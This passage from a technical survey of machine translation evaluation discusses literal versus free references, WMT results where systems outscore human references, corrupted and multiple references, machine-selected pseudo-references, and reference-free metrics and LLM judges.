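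Human references tend to be slightly less literal than machine output. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared human and machine translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties. It scored them from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal), based on measures such as how closely the words and grammar match the source. The human translations averaged 0.582. The language models' averages ranged from 0.594 for the largest Gemma 4 model tested to 0.623 for a small Qwen3 model.

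These results are compatible with the German ones, because a reference can be more literal than text originally written in German and still be freer than most machine translations. The bias depends on how the system's style compares with the reference's. A metric may penalise a system for being more literal than the reference, or for being freer and so sounding less like a translation.

The same experiment shows how hard it can be to tell a freer translation from a worse one. Marmonier and colleagues asked models to improve their translations up to four times. By the fifth version, the largest Gemma 4 model had an index of 0.525, well below the human average. Its error score from MetricX-24, which compared the output with a human reference, rose from 3.50 to 4.10. The translations may have become worse or only moved away from the reference. The score may also have changed because the model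 produced fifth versions for only some of the segments, possibly harder ones.

### When systems overtake the reference

Scoring by closeness to a reference makes most sense if the reference is better than the output. Kim, Park and Kim checked whether it is in *REBEAL* (2026), using WMT's MQM data from 2022 to 2024, in which raters marked errors in the human references as well as in the systems' translations. The scores in the table are average penalties, so lower is better.

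| Year and languages | Reference's rank | Reference's penalty | Best system's penalty | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1 of 16 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 30.3% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 40.5% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86.2% |
| 2023 English–German | 1 of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 58.9% |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30.2% |
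| 2023 Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 86.7% |
| 2024 English–German | 6 of 19 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 41.9% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 18.6% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 31.8% |

The human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. English–German had two references in 2022 and 2024, and the table shows the better one. The other came third in 2022 and ninth in 2024.

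English–German is the only pair that appears in all three years, so the rest of the change could partly reflect the choice of languages. Some gaps are also small. In Japanese–Chinese, the best system led by 0.13 points, far less than the penalty for one minor error per segment. MQM counts errors, so a reference can score worse and still be the version readers enjoy more.

The share of segments with a marked error ranged from 18.6% to 86.7%, but part of that difference may come from the raters and not the translators. Three raters checked each English–Chinese segment in 2022, and three people will usually mark more errors than the single rater used in the other evaluations. Kim and colleagues also note that the two language pairs with the highest shares had the most marked errors in machine output, so the raters for those pairs may simply have marked more.

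When the reference is weak, a better translation can get a lower score. While a system is clearly worse than the reference, correcting its mistakes usually brings its output closer to the reference. Once the system is better, the remaining differences include places where it is right and the reference is wrong or clumsy.

Suppose the reference is the stiff sentence "One can do nothing about that". An old system produces exactly this and gets the maximum BLEU score of 1. A new version writes "There is nothing we can do about it", which is more natural. It shares four words and one two-word sequence with the reference, but no three-word sequence, so it gets the minimum score of 0.

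In the 2024 English–Spanish results, a system that reproduced the human reference word for word would have come first on BLEU, with a perfect score. The raters' error marks would have put it joint eighth with the reference. Learned metrics predict human ratings, so in principle they can score an output above the reference. But the more a metric relies on the reference, the more likely it is to penalise an output for correcting the reference's errors.

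### Mistakes inserted on purpose

To test how metrics respond to faulty references, Kim and colleagues took 705 English segments with German, Chinese and Korean references that people had already revised. They made seven damaged versions of each reference:

- typing errors
- fragments left in English
- the whole text in a different language
- a neighbouring segment in place of the right one
- a neighbouring segment added at the end
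- a negation added or removed
- names replaced by other names, such as "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso"

Researchers scored the same machine translation against a clean reference and a damaged one. Native speakers preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time. The table shows how often each metric scored the translation higher against the damaged reference.

| Metric | Average of all seven | Swapped names | Different language |
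|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15% | 98% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 95% | 0% |
| UniTE | 12% | 65% | 4% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 8% | 27% | 12% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 7% | 23% | 14% |

The two strongest learned metrics handled most kinds of damage well. They did worse on references in the wrong language, probably because their multilingual models represent translations of the same sentence similarly. When the text was in another language, XCOMET's score stayed almost the same for short German references but fell sharply for long ones.

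Every metric did worst on swapped names, especially when only one or a few were wrong. XCOMET scored the translation higher in 38% of segments when the fewest names were swapped, and in 9% when most were. Real references are more like the first case, since 87% of the segments with a marked name error had exactly one.

The damage to the references also changed how the metrics ranked systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, or 36 pairs. With swapped names in the references, chrF reversed the order of six to eight pairs, depending on the language. XCOMET reversed two or three pairs, and MetricX one to three. References in the wrong language barely affected chrF's rankings but reversed three or four pairs for each of the two learned metrics. The other five kinds of damage reversed two pairs at most.

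The results for names need some caution. If the translation has the right name, putting a wrong one in the reference should reduce the overlap, yet chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. The names alone can hardly explain this. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, made the swaps, and it may also have changed other wording and so brought the references closer to machine output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its versions may have a style of their own. If so, the high rates for chrF and BERTScore partly show how strongly these metrics depend on similar wording.

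The paper's claim that no metric detects swapped names is also too strong. MetricX scored the translation higher with the damaged reference in only 23% of segments. A metric that ignored the wrong name and relied on the source would give almost the same score with either reference, and even tiny increases would count as failures.

The ranking test is harsher than ordinary use because it damages every reference. Name errors are much rarer in real references. In the three sets where raters marked them separately, the published rates work out to roughly two to seven per hundred segments. A few wrong names would be unlikely to reverse the ranking of many pairs of systems, though they could matter when two systems have nearly equal scores.

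Kim and colleagues also looked at translators' naturally occurring mistakes. WMT's 2024 English–German data has two human references, so they treated one as a translation and scored it against the other. They used only the 288 segments in which the translation had no marked errors. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 when the reference was also free of marked errors and 0.910 when it wasn't. But the average score from COMETKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, fell even more, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were probably harder to translate or to score, so we can't conclude from this test that the mistakes in the references caused XCOMET's score to drop.

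### What one reference is good for

Developers test too many versions of a system to ask people to rate each one. A single reference requires only one translation per segment, which is far less work than listing every acceptable translation, and developers can reuse it for years.

An automatic comparison is also repeatable. Two laboratories that use the same settings will get the same score for the same output, while two groups of raters may not. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) shows that differences in how researchers prepare the text can change BLEU by more than the gains they report for new methods. The paper introduces SacreBLEU, a program that splits the text into words in a standard way and records settings such as the use of capitals, the smoothing method and the number of references.

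A reference can also reduce some faults of reference-free metrics, which tend to penalise longer translations even when they are just as good. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that this bias was smaller, though still present, in versions of MetricX-24 with access to a reference, probably because the reference indicates a reasonable length.

One reference is often enough to tell good systems from bad ones. Freitag and colleagues compared BLEU's ranking of 22 English–German systems with the ranking from human ratings. With only WMT's standard reference, Kendall's tau was 0.72, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 86% of system pairs. Much of this agreement came from easy comparisons, because the systems varied widely in quality.

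BLEU's ranking was much less reliable among the seven systems that people rated highest. It agreed with the human order for 12 of 21 pairs, reversed eight and tied one. It gave 43.6 points to the system people ranked first, 44.8 to each of the next two, and 46.0, its highest score, to the fourth.

Scores are more trustworthy when the systems being compared are similar. Earlier WMT results cited by Freitag and colleagues showed that automatic and human rankings agreed better within one type of system than across types. Systems based on hand-written rules, for example, tended to use less common wording and lost points for it even when the translation was fluent and accurate. Two versions of one model that differ only in the amount of training data will probably write in much the same style, so any bias in the reference affects both about equally. If one leads by a wide margin over a thousand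 segments, the lead probably reflects a difference in quality.

Scoring against one reference can mislead even when the systems being compared are closely related, if the difference between them affects style. Adding back-translation to a system made its German more natural, but scoring against the standard reference penalised the more natural output.

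## Using more references or better ones

BLEU gives "It can't be helped" a score of 0 when the only reference is "There is nothing we can do about it". Adding "It can't be helped" as a second reference raises its score to 1, but "Nothing to be done" still gets 0. Nobody can collect every good translation of a sentence, so evaluators need to know how much a few extra references help and whether some kinds help more than others.

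### Three ways to combine references

BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the references, and its brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the output's. An evaluator can also score the output against each reference separately and take the maximum or the average.

| Output | Pooled | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't be helped | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
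| Nothing to be done | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| There is something we can do about it | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| There is nothing we can do about it can't be helped | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The last output is nonsense, made by running the two references together at the word "it". Each of its words and two-word sequences occurs in one of the references, so pooling gives it 0.90. The maximum is lower because all the matches have to come from the same reference. The average is lower still, but it also gives only 0.50 to a good translation that matches one reference exactly.

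The second reference contains the word "be", so two of the four words in "Nothing to be done" now match. No two-word sequence matches, so the score stays at 0. With smoothing, it rises from 0.06 to 0.19, still far below the mistranslation's score. A third reference could fix this, but "It's just one of those things" would still score poorly. Each added reference also gives a pooled metric more fragments to match in wrong combinations.

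### Extra translations and paraphrases

In their 2020 experiment with German paraphrases, Freitag and colleagues also tested several references at once. They started with WMT's standard reference for 1,997 English news sentences and commissioned a second German translation from ten professional linguists, who were not allowed to use machine translation. Other linguists then paraphrased both translations. In a trial with 100 sentences, the paraphrasers made only minor changes, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask them to change as much as possible.

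The table shows how well BLEU's ranking of 22 systems matched the human ranking. Raters also scored the references for adequacy, from 0 to 100.

| References | Adequacy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| standard translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| paraphrase of the standard translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| both translations, pooled | | 0.75 |
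| both paraphrases, pooled | | 0.79 |
| all four, pooled | | 0.75 |
| better-rated translation of each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |

Replacing the standard reference with its paraphrase raised tau from 0.72 to 0.79, which put about eight more of the 231 system pairs in the right order. Using both references together worked slightly worse than using the paraphrase alone. The improvement was larger among the seven systems that people rated highest, where the paraphrase raised the number of correctly ordered pairs from 12 of 21 to 19, with the other two tied. However, the seven scores ranged only from 13.3 to 15.1, so some of the gaps were tiny.

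Freitag and colleagues attribute the failure of pooling to habits that translators share. They measured how far each reference departed from the English word order. The two independent translations scored 5.17 and 5.27, while the paraphrases scored 6.43 and 6.88. A second translator who also follows the source phrase by phrase adds some synonyms but few new sentence structures, so a system with a freer style still loses points.

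Pooling the paraphrases with the translations didn't help either. Most of the n-grams that matched a paraphrase had already matched one of the translations, so the paraphrases added few new matches and the score still depended mainly on the literal references.

The adequacy ratings were a poor guide to which reference would work best. Raters scored the paraphrases lowest, perhaps because a translation that reorders the sentence is harder to check against the source. Choosing the better-rated of the two ordinary translations for each sentence did help, putting 18 of the 21 top pairs in the right order. But with these references, the system trained only on existing translations still scored 35.0 BLEU and the one with back-translation scored 34.9, although people had rated the latter more than three points higher out of 100. Selecting accurate references therefore removed many errors but still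 left literal output with an advantage.

Paraphrasing the references seems to matter less for COMET. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored WMT's 2019 and 2020 English–German systems against both the standard and the paraphrased references. The paraphrases lowered the scores sharply but barely changed the rankings (the tau between the two rankings was 0.98). With either set of references, COMET agreed with human judgments on 92.4% of system pairs.

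### Four Czech references of different quality

Extra references look more useful when the aim is to score individual segments. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) used English news with four Czech translations. Two came from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from academics who specialise in translation. The academics' version was the most expensive and was meant to be as good as a translation can be.

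Zouhar and Bojar took pairs of machine translations that raters had scored more than 25 points apart and checked whether metrics ranked them in the same order as the raters. Averaged over six metrics, including BLEU, chrF and two versions of COMET, the agreement (tau) was 0.129 and 0.141 with the standard agencies' references, 0.154 with the high-quality agency's and 0.147 with the academics'. The academics had often restructured sentences to make the Czech more natural, which made it harder for the metrics to match the more literal machine output to their references. Zouhar and Bojar expect such references to work better with language models that write more fluently.

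Scoring against all four references and averaging the results raised tau from 0.154 to 0.166, and taking the maximum gave 0.165. In a further test that drew references at random from the translations and edited versions of them, most of the gain came from the first seven. The gains are small. Ignoring ties, averaging raised the share of pairs that metrics put in the right order from 57.7% to 58.3%. *COMET-poly* (2025) cites this work as showing limited gains from more references, and instead gives the metric other translations of the same source to compare.

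The Czech and German results are compatible, because random mismatches matter for a single segment but hardly affect a ranking based on 1,997 sentences. A second reference makes such mismatches less likely, but if it is also literal, it can't remove the bias towards literal output. Heavy paraphrasing weakens that bias but makes individual matches rarer.

An evaluator also has to split the budget between extra references and extra sentences. Zouhar and Bojar cite a 2013 finding that a test of 3,000 sentences with one reference each could be about as reliable as one of 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each. They also found that an evaluator can use a cheap agency for some segments and an expensive one for others without harming any of the metrics.

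### COMET with two references

COMET accepts only one reference at a time, so users with several have to run it repeatedly and combine the scores. Zouhar and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on WMT's 2023 data. The first takes the maximum score, and the second takes the average. The third runs COMET six times, with the source and the two references swapping places, and lowers the average when the six scores disagree.

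They made 11 comparisons with human rankings, some based on direct scores and others on MQM. The average of two references ranked systems better than the official reference alone in seven comparisons, equally well in two and worse in two. No method was consistently best. The six-run method was best in three comparisons and tied for best in another, but for English into German, judged by direct scores, it did worse than the second reference alone.

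Only the Hebrew–English data had a second human reference. For the other ten comparisons, Zouhar and colleagues used the output of the best-scoring translation system as the second reference, and in five of them this machine translation worked better on its own than the official reference. The change was largest for Chinese into English, where agreement with the MQM ranking rose from 78.3% of system pairs to 90.8%. Raters had placed the official reference for that language pair only 12th of 16, so it had much room for improvement. The result may be partly circular if the system that supplied the second reference was also being ranked.

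### An interval instead of a single score

Scoring a translation against a single reference leaves the score uncertain, and an ordinary metric doesn't measure that uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) modified COMET to return an interval instead of a single score.

1. Run COMET 100 times on the same translation, each time switching off a random tenth of the units in its neural network. Alternatively, train five copies of the model from different starting points and run each once.
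2. If there are several references, repeat this for each one and average the scores run by run.
3. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the resulting scores, and rescale the variance on separate data so that the intervals contain the human score about as often as they should.
4. Report the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a 95% interval.

One of their examples is the English sentence "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" A system translated it into Russian as something like "that's not willing to work", and raters gave the translation −0.82 on a scale where 0 is roughly average. Ordinary COMET gave it 0.59. The new version gave it 0.15, with an interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which is wide enough to give a user reason not to trust the score. For a correct translation, which raters scored at 0.77, the interval was narrower, from 0.67 to 1.37.

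The intervals narrowed as references were added. On English–German data with MQM scores, the average variance was 0.825 with one reference picked at random from three, 0.756 with two and 0.702 with all three. Averaging reduces variance almost automatically, so this alone doesn't show that the scores improved. But their correlation with human scores also rose, from 0.402 to 0.441 to 0.455.

Using all three references worked about as well as using the best one alone (0.452), which helps when nobody knows which one is best. The two ordinary translations together did better, at 0.471. The third reference, a heavy paraphrase, had the lowest correlation on its own, at 0.391. That fits the Czech results, since these scores were also for individual segments.

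The width of an interval is only a rough guide to how wrong a score is. Using the random switching method, Glushkova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the width and the size of the error for English–German MQM scores, but only 0.02 for direct scores of English–Tamil translations. The width shows how much COMET's predictions vary when part of the network is missing, not how much speakers disagree, so raters could be unanimous about a translation with a wide interval.

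### Editing a translation to make a reference

Post-editing, in which a person corrects an existing translation, is usually cheaper than translating from scratch. It can also produce a very useful reference if the editor corrects the output of the system being tested and changes only what is wrong. An editor would leave both "It can't be helped" and "Nothing to be done" unchanged, so each would match its own reference perfectly. Any difference between an output and its reference would be something the editor considered a mistake, but every system needs its own set of references.

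If all systems are scored against one reference made by editing a machine translation, the system that produced the draft will probably have an advantage. The weakest of the four Czech references seems to have been largely an edited version of one competing system's output, which may be one reason it worked poorly.

Zouhar and Bojar also had people edit the four references. Professional editing raised the average tau by 0.025 for the weakest reference but by only 0.002 for the academics' version. Even laypeople's edits raised it for all four references, by 0.011 to 0.019. Editing a cheap reference may therefore be a better use of money than commissioning an ideal one.

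### References chosen by machine

References still improve automatic scoring, even for recent systems. Lavie et al. (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models ranked systems well, but standard metrics with references beat them at scoring segments. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, giving an LLM judge a reference raised its agreement with human scores (Kendall's tau) from 0.41 to 0.46 for fidelity, but only from 0.45 to 0.47 for naturalness, the smallest increase among the five qualities tested.

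For its 2026 metrics task, WMT (2026) labelled each language pair's references as human, post-edited or automatically generated. Ten language pairs in the general translation task had no reference that a person had written or edited. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how pseudo-references were made for these ten pairs and for six others that had human references.

1. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's translation model TranslateGemma, translated 3,277 documents. Most of the models used several prompts, which gave 26 combinations of model and prompt and about 80,000 translations.
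2. Three reference-free metrics scored every translation.
3. A program removed translations that had lost or added markup, such as paragraph tags, and chose one of the rest for each document.
4. GPT-5.5 edited the translations, and its version could replace a choice that was in the wrong language or among the worst-scoring 5%. In the final set this happened for 29 documents.

The first version of the program ranked the translations by two of the metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Kanojia and colleagues ran a language detector over its 3,277 choices and found 154 flagged as the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms where the detector labeled Indonesian text as Malay, so the real number was about 145. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly all in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in another language,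 mostly Ukrainian.

Without a reference, a metric like CometKiwi has no information about which language the translation should be in. For one source document, a film dialogue about a telephone call, MetricX predicted an error score of 1.65 for a fluent Russian version and 2.58 for the best Kazakh one (lower is better). The other two metrics also gave the Russian version better scores.

The final program scores translations with MetricX alone, because that metric had matched human rankings best on the previous year's data. It converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the document's average, then subtracts up to 3 points for the wrong language, depending on how confident the language detector is. This penalty lowered the Russian version from 0.82 to −2.18, so the Kazakh version won with 0.71. When two translations score almost the same, the program prefers the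 one with fewer critical errors according to the metric XCOMET. The language detector flagged none of the final choices as in the wrong language.

### How good the pseudo-references were

WMT included the pseudo-references in its human evaluation as if they were another system's output. On the segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, the pseudo-references averaged 78.0 ESA points and the human translations 83.7. The pseudo-references also scored 5.8 points below human post-edits on the segments that had both.

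The results depended heavily on which model's translation the program chose. When it chose one by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the pseudo-references scored at most about two points below each of six strong competing systems. When it chose one by an open model, they scored 14 to 17 points below all six, and about 24 points below on transcripts of speech. The documents in the two groups seem to have been equally difficult, since Gemini averaged 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second.

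MetricX caused much of this loss. It gave TranslateGemma's translations the best average score of all seven models, but people gave the TranslateGemma translations it selected an average of only 54.1, compared with 80.9 for the Gemini translations it selected. Choosing the highest score out of 26 also favours translations that the metric overrates, and the problem gets worse as the number of candidates grows. The language penalty happened to help for Kazakh and Armenian, because it pushed the choice almost entirely towards GPT-5.5 and Gemini. These two languages were among those where the pseudo-references came closest to the strongest systems.

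Despite these faults, the pseudo-references ranked systems about as well as a human reference. Kanojia and colleagues scored 30 systems with chrF on the 1,363 segments where they could compare the two. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human translations. The test used only chrF and only language pairs with human references, so the result may not apply to the ten pairs that depend on pseudo-references, where some models could barely write the target language.

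### Whether machine references widen the accepted wording

Using seven models gives the test set a wider range of styles than using one. TranslateGemma supplied 25% of the references, GPT-5.5 23%, Gemini 21% and HY-MT (another translation model) 17%. If one model tends to produce literal translations and another freer ones, their biases may partly cancel out over the whole test.

However, each document still has only one reference, which a metric selected from translations by language models. If all seven models write "There is nothing we can do about it", then "It can't be helped" can't become the reference, even though a human translator might have written it. Marmonier and colleagues found that the models they tested translated somewhat more literally than people on average, so the models probably share some habits that won't cancel out. Keeping several of the 26 translations as references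 would cover more wordings, but still only those that models tend to write.

GPT-5.5 got the highest chrF score against the pseudo-references but came eighth in the human evaluation. Some of its chrF lead probably comes from being compared with its own translations. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model wrote each reference, so evaluators can leave out GPT-5.5's references and see how far its score falls.

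That check would not reveal habits that all the models share. Scoring the human translations against the pseudo-references would be a better test. Translations made from scratch came first in WMT's human evaluation, so if they rank much lower by chrF, the pseudo-references are penalising good wording that models rarely use.

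## Scoring a translation without a reference

A program scoring "It can't be helped" as a translation of "Da kann man nichts machen", given only those two sentences, can't deduct points for differing from another translator's "There is nothing we can do about it". But it still applies a standard of good English, which trained metrics get from past human ratings and LLM judges get from their training text and instructions.

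### Learning from human scores

Developers train a reference-free metric on examples that each contain a source text, a translation and a human score for that translation. COMETKiwi predicts the human score, as COMET does, but without a reference. According to Lavie et al., its training examples came from WMT's direct scores from 2017 to 2019 and a separate collection of rated translations. MetricX-25 was built on Google's open model Gemma 3 and trained on direct and MQM scores from 2015 to 2023.

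The raters' taste affects the metric through these scores. Suppose ten people rate a literal and a freer translation of the same sentence. Seven give the literal one 90 and the freer one 70, and three do the reverse. The averages are 84 and 76. A metric trained to minimise squared error learns to predict these averages, so it always ranks the literal version first.

The first stage of MetricX-25's training used standardised scores, a common way to correct for differences in raters' strictness. The usual method subtracts a rater's average from each score and divides by the spread of that rater's scores. This makes strict and lenient raters comparable, but it doesn't correct for the kind of translation they prefer. If the raters favour literal translations, as Freitag and colleagues suspected crowd workers did, the metric learns to favour them too.

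*PEAR* (2026) describes a family of metrics that learn from differences between human scores. Each metric takes a source and two translations, and predicts which translation is better and by how much. Training also pushes the prediction to change sign when the two translations swap places.

### Prompting a judge

An LLM judge needs no rated examples. It can be prompted to give a score, list errors or choose between outputs. For TransRubric, which Tencent released with the translation models in *Hy-MT3* (2026), the judge checks a translation against a list of criteria, labels each problem with a type and severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100.

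In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) prompt OpenAI's small 2025 model GPT-4.1 mini three times.

1. For fluency, the model gets one translated segment without the source and looks for errors as a strict proofreader would.
2. For accuracy, it gets the segment and its source, and looks for mistranslations, additions and omissions.
3. For consistency, it gets the whole translated document and checks whether names and terms stay the same.

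The model rates each error from 1 to 4, and the segment's score is the negative of the sum of these ratings. For example, errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6, and a segment without errors gets 0.

In writing the instructions, the researchers had to decide what counts as an error. In trial runs, the model marked "um" and "uh" in speech transcripts as mistakes, so they told it to ignore them. A subtitler might want those hesitations removed, but a court interpreter might need to keep them. The consistency step also flagged names as inconsistent when only their grammatical endings differed, so the researchers discarded the mildest errors it reported. The remaining errors changed about 10% of the scores but not the order of any two systems.

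A judge that chooses between two translations may favour whichever comes first. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, present each pair in both orders. If one translation wins both times, they may raise its score by a full point. If each wins once, they treat the pair as equal.

### The judge's own habits

Model developers often use other companies' models as judges, and sometimes a judge is also one of the systems being scored. In *Hy-MT3*, the TransRubric score is the average of the scores from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself had the highest average, 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. When an OpenAI model did the scoring with a different prompt, DeepSeek came fourth, though the top four were within 0.6 points of each other. The change of prompt could also explain the difference, but an evaluator should avoid having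 a model judge itself.

The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that their judge ranks text higher when it stays close to machine output. The judge gave human post-edits of machine translations an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs, and human translations made from scratch an average rank of 13.3 across seven. Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both kinds, and in both pairs the post-edit ranked first and the translation from scratch ranked 15th.

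Before the human results were available, Kim and colleagues suggested that the post-edits may have been more polished, or that the judge may penalise the freer choices of people who translate from scratch. WMT's human raters have since ranked the translations from scratch first, which weakens the first explanation. The pattern also fits the results for novels, where metrics scored machine translations above human ones.

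Part of the problem may be that the judge handles some of the languages poorly. Three of the seven pairs were into Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin, which have few speakers. For Ladin, the judge ranked GPT OSS 120B first and the human translation 15th. GPT OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, averaged 18th across all languages.

### Results from WMT in 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation task compared 48 metrics and judges. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references. Professional translators wrote all the references without machine help.

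| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Ranking systems | Scoring segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3 as judge) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
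| Sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The segment figure compares translations of the same segment in pairs. It is the share of pairs that the scorer put in the same order as the raters, with ties taken into account. The system figure, called soft pairwise accuracy, also depends on certainty, so a scorer loses credit if it reports a clear difference between two systems that the raters could barely separate.

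References still helped, raising TASER's segment score by 0.050 and MetricX-25's by 0.015. The three best segment scorers were YiSi-1 (which compares the meanings of words), chrF and BERTScore, all of which depend on a reference. GPT-4.1, which used no reference, was best at ranking systems.

Surprisingly, chrF, which only counts shared characters, beat newer metrics. Lavie et al. mention several differences from earlier years, including harder and longer texts, fewer segments and more varied languages, but they did not find the cause. Switching to a simpler measure of system ranking made little difference.

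In this test, COMETKiwi did no better than Sentinel-cand, a baseline that receives only the translation, so access to the source gave COMETKiwi no visible advantage. WMT's special test sets also showed that evaluation programs can score fluent text too highly when its meaning is wrong.

The benefit of a reference depended on its quality. Lavie et al. compared two groups of language pairs. In the first group, of five pairs, people had ranked the reference above every system. In the second, of three pairs, they had ranked it around the middle. Agreement with the human ranking of systems was 0.15 lower in the second group for chrF, but up to 0.20 higher for several small LLM judges. For GPT-4.1, it was only 0.03 lower. The languages also differed between the groups, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference.

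Judges were much worse at locating errors than at ranking systems. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best judges reached a character-level F1 of 9–13%, while human annotators reached 47%. A judge can therefore rank systems much as people do without finding the same errors.

### Results from WMT in 2026

For 2026, *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's findings for eight priority language pairs.

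| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Ranking systems | Scoring segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges now led on segments as well as systems. Tencent's own TransRubric, also run without references and with Gemini 3.6 Flash as its judge, scored 0.920 for systems and 0.744 for segments.

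These results don't show that references have stopped helping, because no judge in the table was tested both with and without a reference. By then, WMT had also switched to post-edited and machine-selected references.

The segment measure changed as well. DiIanni and Deutsch's *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* introduces Pairwise Difference Pearson. For each pair of translations of the same text, it calculates the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores, then measures how well the two sets of differences correlate. A value of 0.736 is therefore a correlation, while the 2025 figures were shares of correctly ordered pairs.

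Large differences influence such a correlation more than small ones. If people score one pair of translations 90 and 20 and another 88 and 85, getting the first pair right raises a metric's correlation far more than getting the second right. This makes sense for catching serious failures, but a metric can score well and still be poor at choosing between two good translations.

### Bad translations and good ones

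Reference-free scorers can miss even very bad translations. Lavie et al. looked at translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, often because the system had used the wrong language, dialect or script. For English into Serbian, a second human annotator identified these translations with an F1 of 86%. GPT-4.1 reached 74%, COMETKiwi 55% and MetricX-25 without a reference 51%, even though the researchers chose the best cut-off score for each.

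High percentages can be misleading here. For English into Egyptian Arabic, Claude 4 reached 77%, but a baseline that didn't use the translation reached 76%. Flagging every Arabic output would have worked almost as well as Claude 4 because so many of them were very bad. The human annotator reached 98%.

The MENT benchmark from Tian and colleagues gives a better idea of how metrics handle the stronger systems. It covers translation in both directions between Chinese and English, with texts from social media, poetry and literature, and sentences with idioms and cultural references. Translating these texts word for word often fails. Ten systems, ranging from the older translation model NLLB to Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated 753 source texts, giving 7,530 translations. At least two annotators with translation degrees scored each translation on a five-point scale.

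Here are the results for ranking the ten systems from Chinese into English.

| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | System pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | yes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 40 of 45 |
| GEMBA-DA (GPT-4o as judge) | no | 0.97 | 0.88 | 39 of 45 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 0.91 | 0.06 | 23 of 45 |
| MetricX-24 | no | 0.88 | −0.02 | 22 of 45 |

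The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman uses only their ranks. One system far below the others can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the metric can't order the rest. That probably happened to COMETKiwi. If it correctly put the weakest system last, that accounts for nine of its 23 correct pairs, and it ordered only 14 of the other 36 correctly, which is worse than guessing. By the same calculation, GEMBA-DA ordered 30 of the 36 correctly.

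For individual texts, the judges' lead was smaller. GEMBA-DA put 59% of pairs from Chinese into English in the right order, and COMETKiwi 52%.

Tian and colleagues also built a judge that can search the web, called RATE (unrelated to the human evaluation protocol of the same name). In RATE, one model decides whether to request a score, look up an unfamiliar expression or compare the translation with one that already has a score. RATE ordered 44 of the 45 system pairs correctly from Chinese into English. On a 100-point measure that averages several kinds of agreement, RATE scored 80.4, GEMBA-DA 77.2, COMET 69.0 and COMETKiwi 42.8. Without web search, RATE lost 5.1 points from Chinese into English but only 0.5 from English into Chinese. Tian and colleagues suggest that historical allusions in Chinese writing make background knowledge more useful.

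The results depend heavily on the type of text. On ordinary English–German data from WMT's 2023 task, RATE ordered 52.3% of segment pairs correctly, while MetricX-23 without a reference ordered 60.3% correctly. The trained metrics therefore do better on text like their training data, and their failure on slang and poetry doesn't extend to all other text.

### Correlations above 0.9 between raters

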